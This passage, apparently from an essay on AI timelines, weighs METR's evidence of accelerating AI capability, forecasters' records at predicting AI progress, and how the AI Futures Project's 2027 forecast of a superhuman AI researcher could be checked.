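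However, METR's estimate is for "well-specified tasks", which models already do best. Extending it to all white-collar work requires much the same leap as going from a theorem to general intelligence. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs seem to explain much of it.

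In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks those who changed their minds because of METR should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration.

Past forecasts give the shorter dates some support. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18. But accurate forecasts of what AI can do may not accurately predict what it will be used for. Patel observed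 in 2025 that models become more impressive at the rate optimists predict, but more useful at the rate pessimists predict.

Outsiders will be able to check the AI Futures Project's forecast fairly soon. A company that would rather have only AI researchers has little reason to recruit human ones, so if Anthropic and its rivals are still competing for human researchers at the end of 2027, the forecast was probably wrong. The condition about a deliberate slowdown makes this harder to judge, because OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026. To keep the forecast testable, the AI Futures Project would have to say in advance how long a pause must be to count as a deliberate slowdown.
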